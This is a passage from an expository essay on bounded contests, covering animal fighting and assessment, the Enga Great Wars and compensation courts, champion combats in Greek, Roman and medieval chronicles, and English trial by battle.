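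Fighting does more harm to red deer. *The Functions of Antlers* (Clutton-Brock, 1982) reports that on the Scottish island of Rhum up to 6% of rutting stags were permanently injured each year, and about a quarter showed some damage, including broken antlers. In two Russian samples, the rut accounted for 13% and 29% of adult male deaths. Mule deer, which Maynard Smith and Price had described as fighting "furiously but harmlessly", also often get hurt. One observer followed 21 mature bucks for a season, and 19% were wounded. Small yearly risks also add up. If fights kill 4% of bull moose a year, they will kill about a third of them over ten years of rutting.

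A stag's roar indicates his size because its resonances depend on the length of his vocal tract, which depends on body size. Stags can lengthen the tract while roaring by pulling the larynx down, but only as far as the breastbone. According to *Roaring High and Low*, the lowest resonances a Scottish stag can produce therefore still indicate his size. Fallow bucks lengthen their vocal tracts by 52% on average, according to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*, and their lowest resonances also remain accurate indicators of size. If every male lowers his resonances as far as his anatomy allows, larger males still sound larger than smaller ones.

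In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intra-sexual agonistic interactions*, Reby, McComb and colleagues played stags roars with resonances altered to suggest callers of different sizes. The stags paid more attention to callers that sounded larger and roared back at them more. Changing only the pitch, which is separate from the resonances, made no detectable difference in a small experiment described in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0) to Assess Rivals?* These experiments show that stags notice a rival's size, but not that the smaller stag then leaves. Clutton-Brock also found little good evidence that stags judge one another by their antlers, which he thinks evolved mainly as weapons.

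Determination is easier to fake than size, since any animal could put on a furious display. Biologists still disagree about whether such displays can be reliable. The risk of provoking a rival that really is determined might deter a bluffer. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that male elephants have a better signal. During musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face, and other elephants keep away.

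The best recent test of whether animals compare themselves with their rivals is unfavourable to the assessment model. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined results from 36 species. If losers make the comparison, they should give up sooner against a stronger winner. If they instead fight until they reach their own limit, contest length should depend only on the loser's strength. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength made no consistent difference. Of the other 14 species, five fitted the first explanation, five fitted the second and four fitted neither.

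Massote and colleagues had expected the opposite, because comparison seems most useful where fighting is dangerous. They suggest that weapons evolve in species where a loser has few other chances to breed and so keeps fighting even against a stronger rival. The figures are averages, and animals in some species compare themselves with rivals during displays but stop comparing once they make contact. Still, a weaker animal may often leave because it is exhausted, without having learned anything about its rival.

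Learning a rival's strength can also lead to an attack. *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp* (Moore, Obbard and colleagues, 2008) reports observations of 36 fights between males of a *Philotrypesis* species. Only six were over an identifiable chance to mate. The fighters were less evenly matched than pairs chosen at random. Males seemed to pick out weaker rivals and attack them before they could compete for females.

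### When the future is worth little

An animal that dies in a fight loses whatever it could have gained later by leaving. In the Hawk-Dove game, the value of that future replaces the loss from injury. An animal whose future is worth 10 should not risk it in an even fight for a prize worth 2. If its future is worth only 1, fighting is better than leaving, with an expected gain of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (Enquist and Leimar, 1990) extended the assessment model so that a fight could end when one animal gave up or was killed. The value of the prize relative to the value of the future was an important influence on the result.

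Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though they are probably related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony and the others have almost no chance of reproducing. Many wingless male fig wasps can mate only inside the fig where they hatched. In one Australian species, about 25% of males suffer fatal injuries (Bean and Cook 2001, *Male mating tactics and lethal combat in the nonpollinating fig wasp Sycoscapter australis*). Across fig wasp species, males injure each other more severely where fewer females emerge in each fig.

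Female fig wasps provide a closer comparison. They enter a fig to lay their eggs in its flowers and rarely leave it. Dunn, Jandér and colleagues (2015), in *Mortal combat and competition for oviposition sites in female pollinating fig wasps*, put pairs of females into figs in Brazil. The wasps fought in 22 of 28 pairs, and 20 of those fights ended in a killing. No fight began until one wasp had started laying, and that wasp won 18 times. Outside the figs, wasps of the same species only pushed. In Panama, a related species that uses the same kind of tree showed aggression in only one of nine pairs, and neither wasp was hurt.

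Females in both places have little future outside the fig, so a short future cannot explain the difference. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the number of flowers does, with about 96 per female in Brazil and 325 in Panama. A female gains little by killing a rival when there are enough flowers for both. But the comparison covers only two populations, each of a different wasp species, so something else could be responsible. Observers in Florida, where figs are also less crowded, reported no aggression in about 50 pairs of a third species.

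Animals are more likely to kill their rivals when they cannot leave. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* describes male worms that kill each other inside a dead insect, and lists concentrated resources and having no way out among the conditions that favour fatal fighting.

Leimar and McNamara think the question of when animals fight dangerously is essentially resolved, and they give the value of the future more weight than the threat of retaliation. Leimar helped build the theory he is judging, but evidence from fig wasps, queens and spiders makes this the best-supported part of the subject. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* is more critical of the field as a whole. It finds little direct evidence for the field's game-theory models, partly because researchers have mostly measured how contests end and not what happens during them.

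### What carries over to groups and states

The importance of the future should carry over to human contests, because it depends on what a loser has left and not on how an animal thinks. A village that expects to be expelled if it loses has little reason to respect a limit on weapons. Rivals who want a contest to stay limited therefore have to leave the loser somewhere to go and something worth keeping. Future contests can restrain an animal even if its opponents will all be strangers, whereas the repeated lotteries in the bargaining models needed the same rivals to meet again.

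Simple limits may also carry over from animal contests to human ones. Maynard Smith and Price thought a snake could more easily inherit a rule against using its fangs than a rule to bite only up to a certain force. They compared this with the lines between fair and foul blows in boxing and between conventional and nuclear weapons.

Their Retaliator strategy is weaker evidence about states, since Leimar and McNamara think it came from Cold War theories of deterrence, such as Schelling's. Price knew that literature well and had a contract for a book on the Cold War, but never finished it.

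Selection produces stable behaviour without foresight, by acting on variants among huge numbers of animals over many generations. *The evolutionarily stable strategy, animal contests, parasitoids, pest control and sociality* notes that biologists model animals drawn at random from a large population, while economists model particular rivals competing for a particular prize. States are much more like the economists' rivals. There are too few of them, and they change too quickly, for selection to have removed the reckless ones. But they can foresee a disastrous war and agree on limits beforehand.

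States can also change their weapons between contests. A state that loses a limited clash can study what went wrong and rearm, so the result may be a poor guide to who would win a few years later. A stag cannot design better antlers after a defeat, and a deeper roar will not help it much unless its body is also larger.

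## Fieldwork on ritual battles

Before Europeans arrived, the Enga, who grow sweet potatoes for themselves and their pigs in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, learned from a ruinous war and designed a less harmful kind. They called the new contests *yanda andake*, or Great Ceremonial Wars.

The fullest account is in *A Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea* (Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu 2024). In 1985, Wiessner, an anthropologist, and Tumu, who directed the Enga cultural centre, began recording the oral histories of about 110 tribes. Pupu, a lawyer, joined them later. Some of the elders they interviewed had fought in the last Great Wars, and others had heard about earlier ones from their fathers and grandfathers.

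After the sweet potato reached the Enga, 350 to 400 years ago, tribes fought large wars for fertile land in the Ambum valley. The winners then quarrelled with their own allies, young men wanted to keep fighting, and migration disrupted trade. Around the mid-nineteenth century, tribes began to fight wars that kept some attractions of the old ones, such as big alliances, displays of strength and gifts to allies, but did much less damage. Four pairs of opponents fought these Great Wars, usually every eight to twenty years, and the last one ended around 1940. The quarrels behind them were old and sometimes slight. One began with a peeping Tom, and another concerned the trade in salt and stone axes.

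### How a Great War worked

Each side consisted of a tribe or pair of tribes, known as the "owners of the fight", and their allies. The owners asked other tribes to host them. For weeks or months, the warriors lived in their hosts' houses, ate with them and fought alongside their men in an area set aside for the battles, so neither side could win or lose land. The hosts had to plant extra gardens beforehand because sweet potatoes do not keep long. The owners had to raise pigs to repay them, and a large pig took five or six years to grow.

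Before the fighting, both sides danced together with their hosts and allies. Leaders boasted about their warriors and mocked the enemy for giving away so little after the previous war. On the appointed day, the leaders met on the battlefield, embraced or exchanged axes, and called for the battle to begin.

The warriors then fought much as they did in ordinary wars, except that the rules forbade ambushes and raids. The rules also forbade killing the *watenge*, who led the war and would later organise the gifts. Opponents instead tried to humiliate them by catching them briefly and plucking the plumes from their headdresses. In the more recent wars, four or five men died. Their relatives mourned them but did not avenge them, because these were said to be wars without anger. When the leaders agreed to stop, the warriors lined up their weapons and threw them into the river.

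According to Darmangeat, the side with fewer deaths won, but winning mattered much less than showing skill and courage. He therefore places the Great Wars among agreed fights that were not meant to end a dispute. The losers did not have to give up any land or claim, so the hardest problem in the bargaining models, getting a loser to give up the prize, never arose.

### Who gained from keeping the limits

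The exchanges after a Great War lasted from two to four years. The owners of the fight repaid their hosts with butchered pork and later with live pigs, cassowaries and other valuables. Allies received compensation for their dead. Enemies gave each other nothing because custom strictly forbade it. After the last Great War, more than twenty clans killed between 1,000 and 2,000 pigs in a single day. Ambone Mati, who saw two of the last wars, told the researchers that people had "planned and planted" the wars "like a garden" for the sake of these exchanges.

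Almost everyone involved had something to gain. Each warrior chose a host family, usually relatives, who became his trading partners. Hosts received far more pork than they could have produced in a year. Young men courted the hosts' daughters at night and sometimes married them. The *watenge* gained influence well beyond their own clans. The enemy helped choose them by challenging particular men to come forward. All these people would have lost a great deal if an ambush had turned the contest into an ordinary war.

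Warriors had less obvious reasons to spare enemy leaders, since those leaders would organise gifts for the other side. Each side probably expected that killing an enemy leader would bring retaliation against its own. Many fighters also had relatives among the opposing hosts and allies, or hoped to trade with them later.

Lemonnier's *It's the arrow's fault!* describes the Anga of New Guinea, whose main collective activities were war and male initiation. Unlike other societies on the island, they had no ceremonial exchanges that could temporarily replace war.

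The Great Wars interrupted some ordinary wars, because clans on the same side had to end their wars with each other before they could fight together. But Enga clans also fought ordinary wars throughout the period, and nobody can say how many more they would have fought without the Great Wars. Oral histories are good evidence about rules, motives and who received the pigs, but estimating the number of wars avoided would require yearly counts from similar tribes with and without Great Wars, and no such counts exist.

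Elders may also have remembered the wars too fondly. Several had been young men at the time, and one recalled crying on the way home because the fun was over. The families of the dead may have felt differently. Wiessner and colleagues suspect that the earliest Great Wars were less orderly, but the oral record is too thin to trace how the rules developed.

### Why the Great Wars ended

The Great Wars became too popular. Eventually most able-bodied men in a tribe or pair of tribes were fighting for months at a time, with hundreds of allies to feed, and households had to produce nearly all the food and pigs themselves.

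Meanwhile, clans in eastern Enga had developed a cheaper way to gather wealth. In the Tee Cycle, a man could ask his partners for pigs, they could ask theirs, and so on along a chain of clans. This gave him credit from people he was not related to. He handed out the pigs at a public ceremony and repaid his partners in a later phase. Some leaders took part in both systems and used pigs from the Tee to pay for Great Wars.

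The war between the Yakani and the Sene-Yokasa ended first, around 1900. Both were already in the Tee Cycle, and their hosts, who lived between two of its routes, realised they could get similar benefits without the burden of a war. The Yanaitini, who had to fight far from home, settled with their hosts by giving them land that contained valuable salt pools. As other Great Wars ended, the last one drew more and more fighters. Its organisers changed the hosts and the battleground twice before they too joined the Tee.

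The participants gave up the fighting once they could get the pigs and partners without it. Colonial officials had little to do with this. They opened their first post among the Enga in 1939 and did not extend their control until after the Second World War. A bounded contest can therefore disappear without having failed, if people find another way to get what they wanted from it.

The Tee Cycle also became violent. By the early 1950s it had so many participants that rival alliances of leaders used deceit, murder and even tribal fights to block one another's plans. The last cycle to cover most of the network began in 1978.

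### Paying for the enemy's dead

The Enga limited killing in ordinary wars by making it expensive. Clans began to compensate enemies as well as allies for their dead from about 1850, when good land was becoming scarcer and keeping neighbours was often better than driving them out.

The victim's clan first gave the killer's clan small gifts, such as piglets, axes and salt. These obliged the killer's clan to return enough live pigs to more than repay the gifts. The exchanges could last two years or longer, and a man who took revenge in the meantime risked losing the pigs his family still expected. The killer's clan could have refused to pay, but it feared a revenge killing. Leaders took special care to satisfy poor men in the victim's clan, who were the most likely to be left out, and sometimes gave up their own pigs to do so.

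An Enga clan had reason to restrain its own warriors because it would have to pay for their killings. Wiessner and colleagues trace many rules of Enga warfare to this cost. Warriors were not supposed to kill women or children, burn women's houses, finish off the wounded or kill anyone on a third clan's land.

Enga warriors did not always obey the rules of fighting. *War Before Civilization* (Keeley 1996) describes raiders who surrounded houses before dawn and speared the people inside through the walls, and warriors who hacked wounded enemies to pieces. In the wars that the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt studied, fought between about 1900 and 1955, killers' clans paid compensation for 25 of 28 deaths in wars within a tribe, but for only 20 of 36 in wars between tribes. Wiessner dated these wars more accurately and concluded that clans had paid for a larger share of the deaths between tribes,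 at least up to 1950.

The payments settled deaths but not territory. Victors often left conquered land empty for years because of continuing tension, and losers often regained it through a later war or a payment.

### Limited battles beside unlimited raids

The archaeologist Keeley argues in his book that scholars have badly underestimated how deadly war was in societies without states. Ethnographers wrote mostly about formal battles because these were large, long and dramatic. Men in paint and feathers shouted insults, shot at each other from near maximum range and often stopped after a few casualties. Small parties also killed people in ambushes and night raids, but few outsiders saw these.

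His clearest example is the Dugum Dani, in the western half of New Guinea. Before a battle, they sent a herald to the enemy's border to shout a challenge, and went home if the enemy declined. In just under six months, they and their enemies fought seven battles, in which two men died. Nine raids in the same period killed seven people. An observer who saw only the battles would have missed more than three quarters of the deaths.

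The anthropologist Karl Heider, who studied the Dani, distinguished a "ritual" phase of their warfare from a "secular" one. The limits on Dani battles did not extend to the wider conflict, and the secular phase could be far worse than any raid. Keeley mentions a confederation of 1,000 people that lost nearly 13% of its members in the first hour of a surprise attack. This appears to be a massacre that Heider recorded among the Dani in 1966.

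A formal battle could also escalate when one side fled. Among the Maring, another New Guinea people, one clan of 600 lost 3% of its members in a battle and another 2% in the rout that followed. Refusing to fight was no safer, because Maring challengers invaded at once if they got no answer.

The *ganygarr* of northern Australia, a battle that both sides agreed to and fought without limits, was supposed to end a quarrel for good. Warner described it as "a spear fight to put an end to spear fights". Despite its heavy death toll, such a fight might save lives if it ended years of revenge killings. Testing this would require counting the killings between the same groups before and after a *ganygarr*, and Warner reported only two such fights, which is too few.

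On the North American Plains, counting coup limited the fighting much less than its reputation suggests. Warriors won honour for risky acts, such as stealing a horse from an enemy camp, rescuing a wounded comrade or being among the first to touch an enemy, but not for killing from a distance. Killing with a hand-held weapon also counted, and warriors often died trying to touch an enemy's body that his friends were defending. Keeley compares coups to medals, which reward soldiers for taking risks but don't make a war less deadly. Plains warriors also took scalps, and mourners sometimes sent out parties to kill enemies who had no part in the death.

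A low death toll in a formal battle is therefore evidence of reduced violence only if the battle replaced other killing. The rules of a Great War forbade raids, so the four or five battle deaths probably accounted for most of the killing between the two sides while it lasted. Among the Dani, raids continued alongside the formal battles. Keeley also found that several peoples fought controlled battles only against opponents of the same tribe or language, and fought foreigners without rules. The Great Wars fit this pattern, since all the participants were Enga.

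### How deadly were these societies?

Keeley goes further, claiming that war usually killed a larger share of people in societies without states than in even the most war-torn modern countries. One Yanomamo village in Venezuela suffered 25 raids in fifteen months and lost 5% of its population. Keeley answers critics who blame such violence on contact with Europeans by pointing to older graves. In a cemetery in central Illinois from about 1300, 16% of the 264 people had died violently, and at Crow Creek in South Dakota archaeologists found a pre-Columbian mass grave of some 500 people.

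This evidence shows that people fought deadly wars before any Europeans arrived, but it is much weaker evidence of the average death rate. A small village can lose a twentieth of its people in one bad year and nobody in the next ten, and an ethnographer is more likely to write about the bad year.

Wiessner thinks that earlier death rates may have been lower than some scholars suggest. She told Pacific Standard, for *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars*, that people could not have lived under such stress for long. This is a guess, and her own figures cannot confirm or refute it. Historical accounts of 84 Enga wars give an average of 3.7 deaths per war before colonial rule. But those accounts cover 350 years, and the Enga recently fought 501 wars in 20 years, so the elders had probably forgotten most of the earlier ones. Without knowing how often people fought, we cannot reliably estimate a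 yearly death rate from an average per war. The average also leaves out refugees who died of cold or hunger, who Meggitt thought were numerous.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over history, accepts that villages had ways of restraining it. But he told Science News (*In New Guinea, peace comes with a price*) that complex societies need a state to keep order, and that even at their most peaceful the Enga have had several times the homicide rate of Western countries. In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki (2024) says the wider debate about the origins of war and peace is at an impasse, and argues that cooperation between groups probably existed alongside intermittent violence.

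Keeley's narrower point matters more here and is hard to dispute. Anyone who wants to know whether a ritual battle saved lives has to count the deaths away from the battlefield too.

### What guns did

Australian officials suppressed most Enga warfare in the 1960s, but it returned shortly before Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. In the 1980s, clans still fought with bows and arrows. They knew about guns but had kept them out of their wars to avoid carnage. Wiessner used to take her lunch up a hill to watch the fighting, which she compared to a football game.

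In 1990 some young men broke the rule against guns, to the dismay of most people. The rule was clear, but once one clan had a rifle, its enemies felt they needed one too. Clans got shotguns and M-16s from businessmen and politicians or through the police and the army. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) examines what followed, using data on 501 wars fought between 1991 and 2010 and 129 customary court sessions.

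Men aged about 17 to 28 took control of the wars. Clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos", and ambushes and raids replaced open battles. When one elder tried to settle a conflict in the old way, young men with high-powered weapons told him, "Get out of here, old man." The elders' authority had rested on their skill in persuading people and arranging payments, which was of little use when a few armed youths could start a war without their clan's consent.

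The wars killed 4,816 people in twenty years, about 1% of the population of Enga province, and drove thousands from their homes. The Yanomamo village lost a much larger share, 5%, in fifteen months, so treating a village's worst year as typical can be misleading.

The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives the average number of deaths per war:

| Period | Average deaths per war |
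|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

### How courts and compensation brought deaths down

By the late 2000s, wars were still breaking out, but clans were stopping them much earlier. The share of wars that killed 51 to 300 people fell from 9% in 1991–1995 to 1% in 2006–2010, while the share that killed one to five rose from 23% to 74%. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009 and then fell sharply, to 28 in 2010–2011.

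Much of the credit went to customary courts that the state had authorised but barely supervised. A branch called Operation Mekim Save, set up in 1982, dealt with fights between clans. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) describes how senior magistrates, most of them respected local leaders, hear both sides in the open air, over several sessions if necessary, until they agree on compensation. The payment has no upper limit, and clans usually pay considerably more than agreed for the sake of peace and their own honour.

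As in the older system, a whole clan pays for what one of its men has done. When people lived in fear of attack, they celebrated the Rambos as protectors. Later, according to Pacific Standard, they began to shun fighters who repeatedly cost them money, calling them "rubbish men". Wiessner also finds that Enga are gradually accepting men who refuse to fight, although defending the clan used to be a duty.

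Wiessner argues in *Collective Action for War and for Peace* (2019) that conflicts of interest within groups lead to new rules of war. The courts seem to be a good example, because they did not need to reconcile a Rambo with his enemies if they could persuade his relatives to stop supporting him.

Reports that the courts resolved 98% of cases count compensation orders, mediated settlements and agreements to go away and negotiate. In about a quarter of cases, the magistrates sent the parties home to drink Coca-Cola together and make peace. The 98% therefore measures how often a hearing produced some plan, not how often clans paid or stopped fighting.

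The effect of the courts is also hard to separate from other causes. Wiessner names exhaustion and the churches too, and magistrates had recently acquired mobile phones and better vehicles, so they could reach trouble sooner. Average deaths per war had already fallen by almost half between 1991–1995 and 2001–2005, before the main turn to the courts. Exhaustion probably made people willing to stop, and the courts let them do so without either side losing honour.

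### The Enga since 2012

"There are almost no wars now," Wiessner told Live Science in 2012 for the article *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare*. But she and Pupu warned that fighting could return. The province had a growing number of discontented young men, companies and politicians were competing over its natural resources, and people might become less willing to pay for the crimes of clansmen they hardly knew.

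Large-scale killing did return. In February 2024, fighters in Enga killed dozens of men in a single clash, and the Pacific Islands News Association reported the recovery of more than 60 bodies (*More than 60 bodies recovered from PNG*). Between 2006 and 2010, only about one war in a hundred had killed that many people. After a landslide in May, fighting kept aid workers from reaching survivors. O'Regan (2026), in *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?*, found that violence in the province was concentrated near the Porgera gold mine, where people have long disputed land and royalties. Wiessner and Pupu had worried about stakes of this kind, and paying pigs for the dead does not settle who gets the royalties.

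After killings at Laiagam in June 2026, police urged the communities involved to stay calm and leave the matter to the law (Jimal 2026, *Enga PPC says the law will take its course following killings*). In August a state court sentenced a Laiagam man to a total of 50 years for two killings (Jimal 2026, *Enga Provincial Police Command welcomes 50 years combine imprisonment against a man*). Prison removes a dangerous man, but it doesn't give his victims' relatives the compensation that customary courts use to discourage revenge.

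The customary courts had shortened gun wars without removing the guns. That same month, the provincial governor, Sir Peter Ipatas, backed a national amnesty and asked people to surrender illegal firearms, as Dumavi (2026) reported in *Ipatas backs gun amnesty in Enga Province*. A clan that gives up its rifles has to trust its neighbours to do the same, because any clan that secretly keeps a few will have the advantage in the next war.

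## Champion combats and trials by battle in chronicles and court records

The Greek cities of Sparta and Argos fought for land, unlike the two sides in an Enga Great War. About 546 BC they agreed to settle ownership of a district by a fight between picked men, but then fought a full battle for it.

### Three hundred Spartans and three hundred Argives

The Spartans had occupied Thyrea, a frontier district that belonged to Argos, and the Argive army came out to save it. Herodotus, in his *Histories* (translated 1920), writes that the two armies agreed that three hundred men from each side should fight for the land. Everyone else had to go home, because soldiers who stayed to watch might have joined in if they saw their comrades losing.

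By nightfall only three of the six hundred were alive. The two surviving Argives, Alcenor and Chromios, thought they had won and ran to Argos. The surviving Spartan, Othryades, stripped the Argive dead, carried their weapons to his camp and stayed at his post. The armies came back the next day to learn the result. Both sides claimed victory, the Argives because more of their men had survived and the Spartans because the Argives had fled while their own man had stayed. The argument turned into a battle, which the Spartans won after many had died on both sides.

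Both sides seem to have accepted the basic facts. But they had never agreed whether winning meant having more survivors or holding the field, when the fight would end, or who would rule on a doubtful result. Sending the armies home kept soldiers from interfering, but it left three exhausted men to decide for themselves, after dark, whether the fight was over.

A better rule for deciding the winner might not have prevented the battle. The prize was the whole district, more than a loser in the bargaining models would normally give up. Each army had lost only its picked men, so the losing side could still hope to win by fighting. The disputed result may have caused the battle or just given the losing side an excuse for it.

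Herodotus told the story about a century after the event, partly to explain how the Argives and Spartans wore their hair. After their defeat, he writes, the Argives shaved their heads and put a curse on any man who grew his hair before they recovered Thyrea, while the Spartans began to wear theirs long. Later writers added to the story. In one version, which Plutarch attributes to a certain Chrysermus, a league of Greek peoples called the Amphictyons set the terms, inspected the battlefield and ruled for Sparta. The Amphictyons were apparently added because the original story had no judge.

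Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated 1914), gives better evidence that some such fight took place. In 420 BC Argive envoys asked Sparta to submit the district to arbitration, and the Spartans refused to discuss it. The envoys then obtained a clause in a proposed fifty-year truce that let either city challenge the other to a battle for the land, "as on a former occasion, when both sides claimed the victory". Neither city could issue a challenge if either was at war or had the plague, and the winners could not chase the losers across the border. The Spartans at first thought this "mere folly", but they badly wanted Argos as a friend and put it in writing.

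Thucydides does not mention champions or the number three hundred, so the "former occasion" might have been an ordinary battle. The clause, as he reports it, still did not define victory. Argos allied with Athens instead, and the treaty never took effect. The Argives were still asking for the land after more than 120 years, so neither the fight nor the battle that followed had settled the matter for them.

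### Other fights between champions

The most famous story of a people who did submit is about Rome's war with the neighbouring town of Alba Longa in the seventh century BC. *The Kingdom of Rome*, a textbook chapter, reprints the Roman historian Livy's account with notes. As the armies faced each other, the Alban commander, Mettius Fufetius, warned that the Etruscans could attack both peoples once they had worn each other out. He proposed deciding which people should rule the other with less bloodshed. Each army had a set of triplets who would fight as its champions, the Horatii for Rome and the Curiatii for Alba. Before the combat, the two sides swore a treaty that the losing people would submit peacefully. A Roman priest killed a pig with a flint and asked Jupiter to strike the Romans in the same way if they broke their word first.

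Two of the Horatii soon died. The third ran to separate his three wounded opponents, who followed at different speeds, and then turned and killed them one by one. Alba accepted the result. Its leader, Mettius, asked the Roman king, Tullus, for orders, and Tullus told him to keep his soldiers armed in case Rome needed them.

The peace did not last. The Albans blamed Mettius for trusting the fate of the state to three men. To regain their favour, he secretly encouraged two other towns to fight Rome, and during the battle he led his troops towards the hills to wait and see who would win. Tullus had chariots pull Mettius apart, destroyed Alba and moved its people to Rome.

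The story fits the bargaining models fairly well. The Etruscan threat made an ordinary war more dangerous for both towns, which should have made them willing to stake more on the combat. Mettius is like the ruler in Powell's model who would lose too much at home by accepting a settlement that would suit his country. But Livy wrote more than six hundred years later, and he admits that his sources disagreed about which triplets were Roman. According to the notes in *The Kingdom of Rome*, many modern historians regard these stories mostly as myths. The stories show what Livy's readers could believe about champions and oaths, but they are almost worthless as evidence that a town once gave up its independence because three men had died.

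The Combat of the Thirty is much better documented, though much less depended on it. Muhlberger (2001), in *Deeds of Arms*, translates the chronicler Jean le Bel's account. In 1351, during a war over who should rule Brittany, a knight named Beaumanoir, who commanded the castle of Josselin, rode up to the enemy garrison at Ploërmel and proposed a small joust. The garrison's captain, a German mercenary named Blandebourch, answered that jousts were over too soon and suggested twenty or thirty fighters a side. They settled on thirty and swore to it, with hanging as the penalty for anyone who helped the fighters.

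When the sixty men ran out of breath, they agreed to rest, drank wine and washed their wounds. After the fighting resumed, a Frenchman on horseback rode into the English side and scattered it. Blandebourch and eight of his companions died, and the others surrendered and went to Josselin as prisoners. English writers later accused the French of cheating, since everybody was supposed to fight on foot. The terms le Bel reports do not mention horses. He had heard that four or five of the French stayed mounted at the edge of the field but could not confirm it, "for I wasn't there".

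This gap in the rules did less harm than the one at Thyrea because no territory depended on the result. The war in Brittany continued, and the side that won the combat eventually lost the war. Le Bel had spoken to people who were present, which makes him a good source by medieval standards. Jean Froissart's version, which Muhlberger also translates, follows le Bel almost sentence by sentence, including the remark about having heard the story from people who saw it, so it is not independent evidence. It does differ in giving four French dead at the pause, where le Bel gives one. A ballad by a supporter of Beaumanoir's side gives a different motive for the combat, that the garrison had been robbing the local people.

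The Challenge of Barletta took place in 1503, when France and Spain were fighting over the kingdom of Naples. At dinner, a captured French nobleman named La Motte questioned the courage of the Italians in the Spanish army, and thirteen Italian knights fought thirteen French knights over the insult. Each side supplied field judges and two hostages. The winners were to take the losers' weapons and horses and a ransom of 100 ducats per knight. The Italians won, led the French back to Barletta as prisoners and received the ransom.

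Lists of the fighters, judges and hostages survive, and an Italian account prints La Motte's letter accepting the challenge. The letter mentions ten men a side. According to a popular story, La Motte chose thirteen in the hope that superstition would make the Italians refuse, but this looks like a later addition.

Charles of Anjou and King Peter of Aragon agreed to fight for the crown of Sicily at Bordeaux in June 1283, each with a hundred knights, until one side "was hacked to pieces" (Pilling 2019, *Sliced and diced*). They invited Edward I of England, who ruled Bordeaux, to umpire. His neutrality was open to question, since his daughter was engaged to Peter's son.

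The pope took Charles's side and declared Peter deposed ten weeks before the fight. Philip III of France, Charles's nephew, promised sixty of the hundred knights and set out for Bordeaux with an army. Philip had not signed the agreement, and a papal legate formally released him from any obligation to Peter. According to Pilling, Charles and Philip planned to ambush Peter and murder him.

Peter came anyway. In *The hooded knight*, Pilling (2019) describes the king, disguised as a squire, riding with two other men to the lists, the enclosure prepared for the combat, at dawn on 1 June. He sent for Edward's seneschal, the officer who governed the region, to meet him there. Best of Sicily, a website on the island's history, notes that Charles and Peter arrived at different times on the same day. Each could therefore claim to have kept the appointment, and the dispute over Sicily continued.

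The figures for the size of Philip's army come from two Catalan chroniclers, Desclot, who gives 8,000 men, and Muntaner, who gives 12,000. Both wrote from Peter's side, so they had reason to exaggerate the size of the trap. It is much more certain that no combat took place. An agreement between two rivals did not bind a third king who wanted one of them to win, and Peter's hundred knights would have been little use against thousands.

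The fights in Brittany and at Barletta stayed within their limits, while the contests for Thyrea and Sicily did not. Small stakes probably helped. But the winners in Brittany and at Barletta also took the losers prisoner, so these cases are weak evidence of whether losers would have paid if left free. Chroniclers also preferred stories of glory and disaster, so they may have left out any duels that settled a boundary dispute without further trouble.

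### Trial by battle in English land disputes

English courts had a rule for fights without a clear winner, the problem that ruined the fight at Thyrea. If neither champion had won by the time the stars appeared, the land stayed with the person who already held it.

The Normans introduced trial by battle to England after 1066, and until 1179 it was the main procedure for deciding who owned land. In *Trial by Battle*, the economist Leeson (2011) describes a later case, from 1198, in which a man named Matthew claimed a wood at Ellenthorpe as his wife's dowry. He offered to prove his right through his man Utling. The couple who held the wood denied the claim through their own man, Hugh, and the court ordered the two men to fight.

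A claimant to land first had to buy a writ from the king and bring a witness who would swear to his connection with the land, and the holder had to bring a witness too. If the judges still could not decide, the champions handed over a glove with a penny in each finger, and the judges set a day for the fight. The champions carried small shields and short clubs, sometimes tipped with horn. A champion won if he killed his opponent or made him cry "craven", the word for surrender. The loser, if he survived, paid a fine of £3 for perjury and could never again testify in another person's case. Deaths were rare, and the historian M. J. Russell found only one in a land dispute.

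The official explanation for trial by battle was that God would help the side that was in the right. Leeson's explanation starts instead with how hard it was to sell land. A landholder owed services, often military ones, to a lord. A sale could leave the lord with an unreliable tenant and deprive the seller's children of their inheritance, so the seller often needed consent from both the lord and the children. If a court gave land to somebody who would make poor use of it, that person would probably keep it. Judges who could not discover the true owner therefore had a reason to favour whichever party valued the land more. They could not simply ask the parties, because both would have exaggerated its value to them.

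Each party showed how much it valued the disputed land by what it spent on champions. In theory, a claimant's champion had to be a witness who had seen the claimant's ancestor in possession of the land, or whose father had. In practice, judges let claimants hire professionals, and the requirement ended in 1275. The Abbot of Glastonbury paid Henry of Fernberg £20, while John of Smerill, apparently a weaker fighter, agreed to £8. Litigants could also hire champions just to keep them from the other side. In a dispute over fishing rights, the Abbot of Meaux hired seven, and his opponent, another abbot, had to look for someone else.

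Leeson compares this spending to an *all-pay auction*, in which even the losing bidders pay. The comparison is not exact, because Smerill's contract promised him the £8 only if he won, so his employer would have saved most of the money if he lost. Leeson thinks, however, that hiring a champion probably always cost something in advance.

### Why a fight might cost less than an auction

A court could have found the higher bidder by auctioning the land instead of holding a combat. Leeson objects that an auction would have encouraged false claims. If the judges or the king received the money, they would have had a reason to promote such claims, and if the loser received it, anyone could have made money by challenging a neighbour's title. Champions also had a reason to encourage disputes, which gave them work, but Leeson argues that they received less than an auction would have raised.

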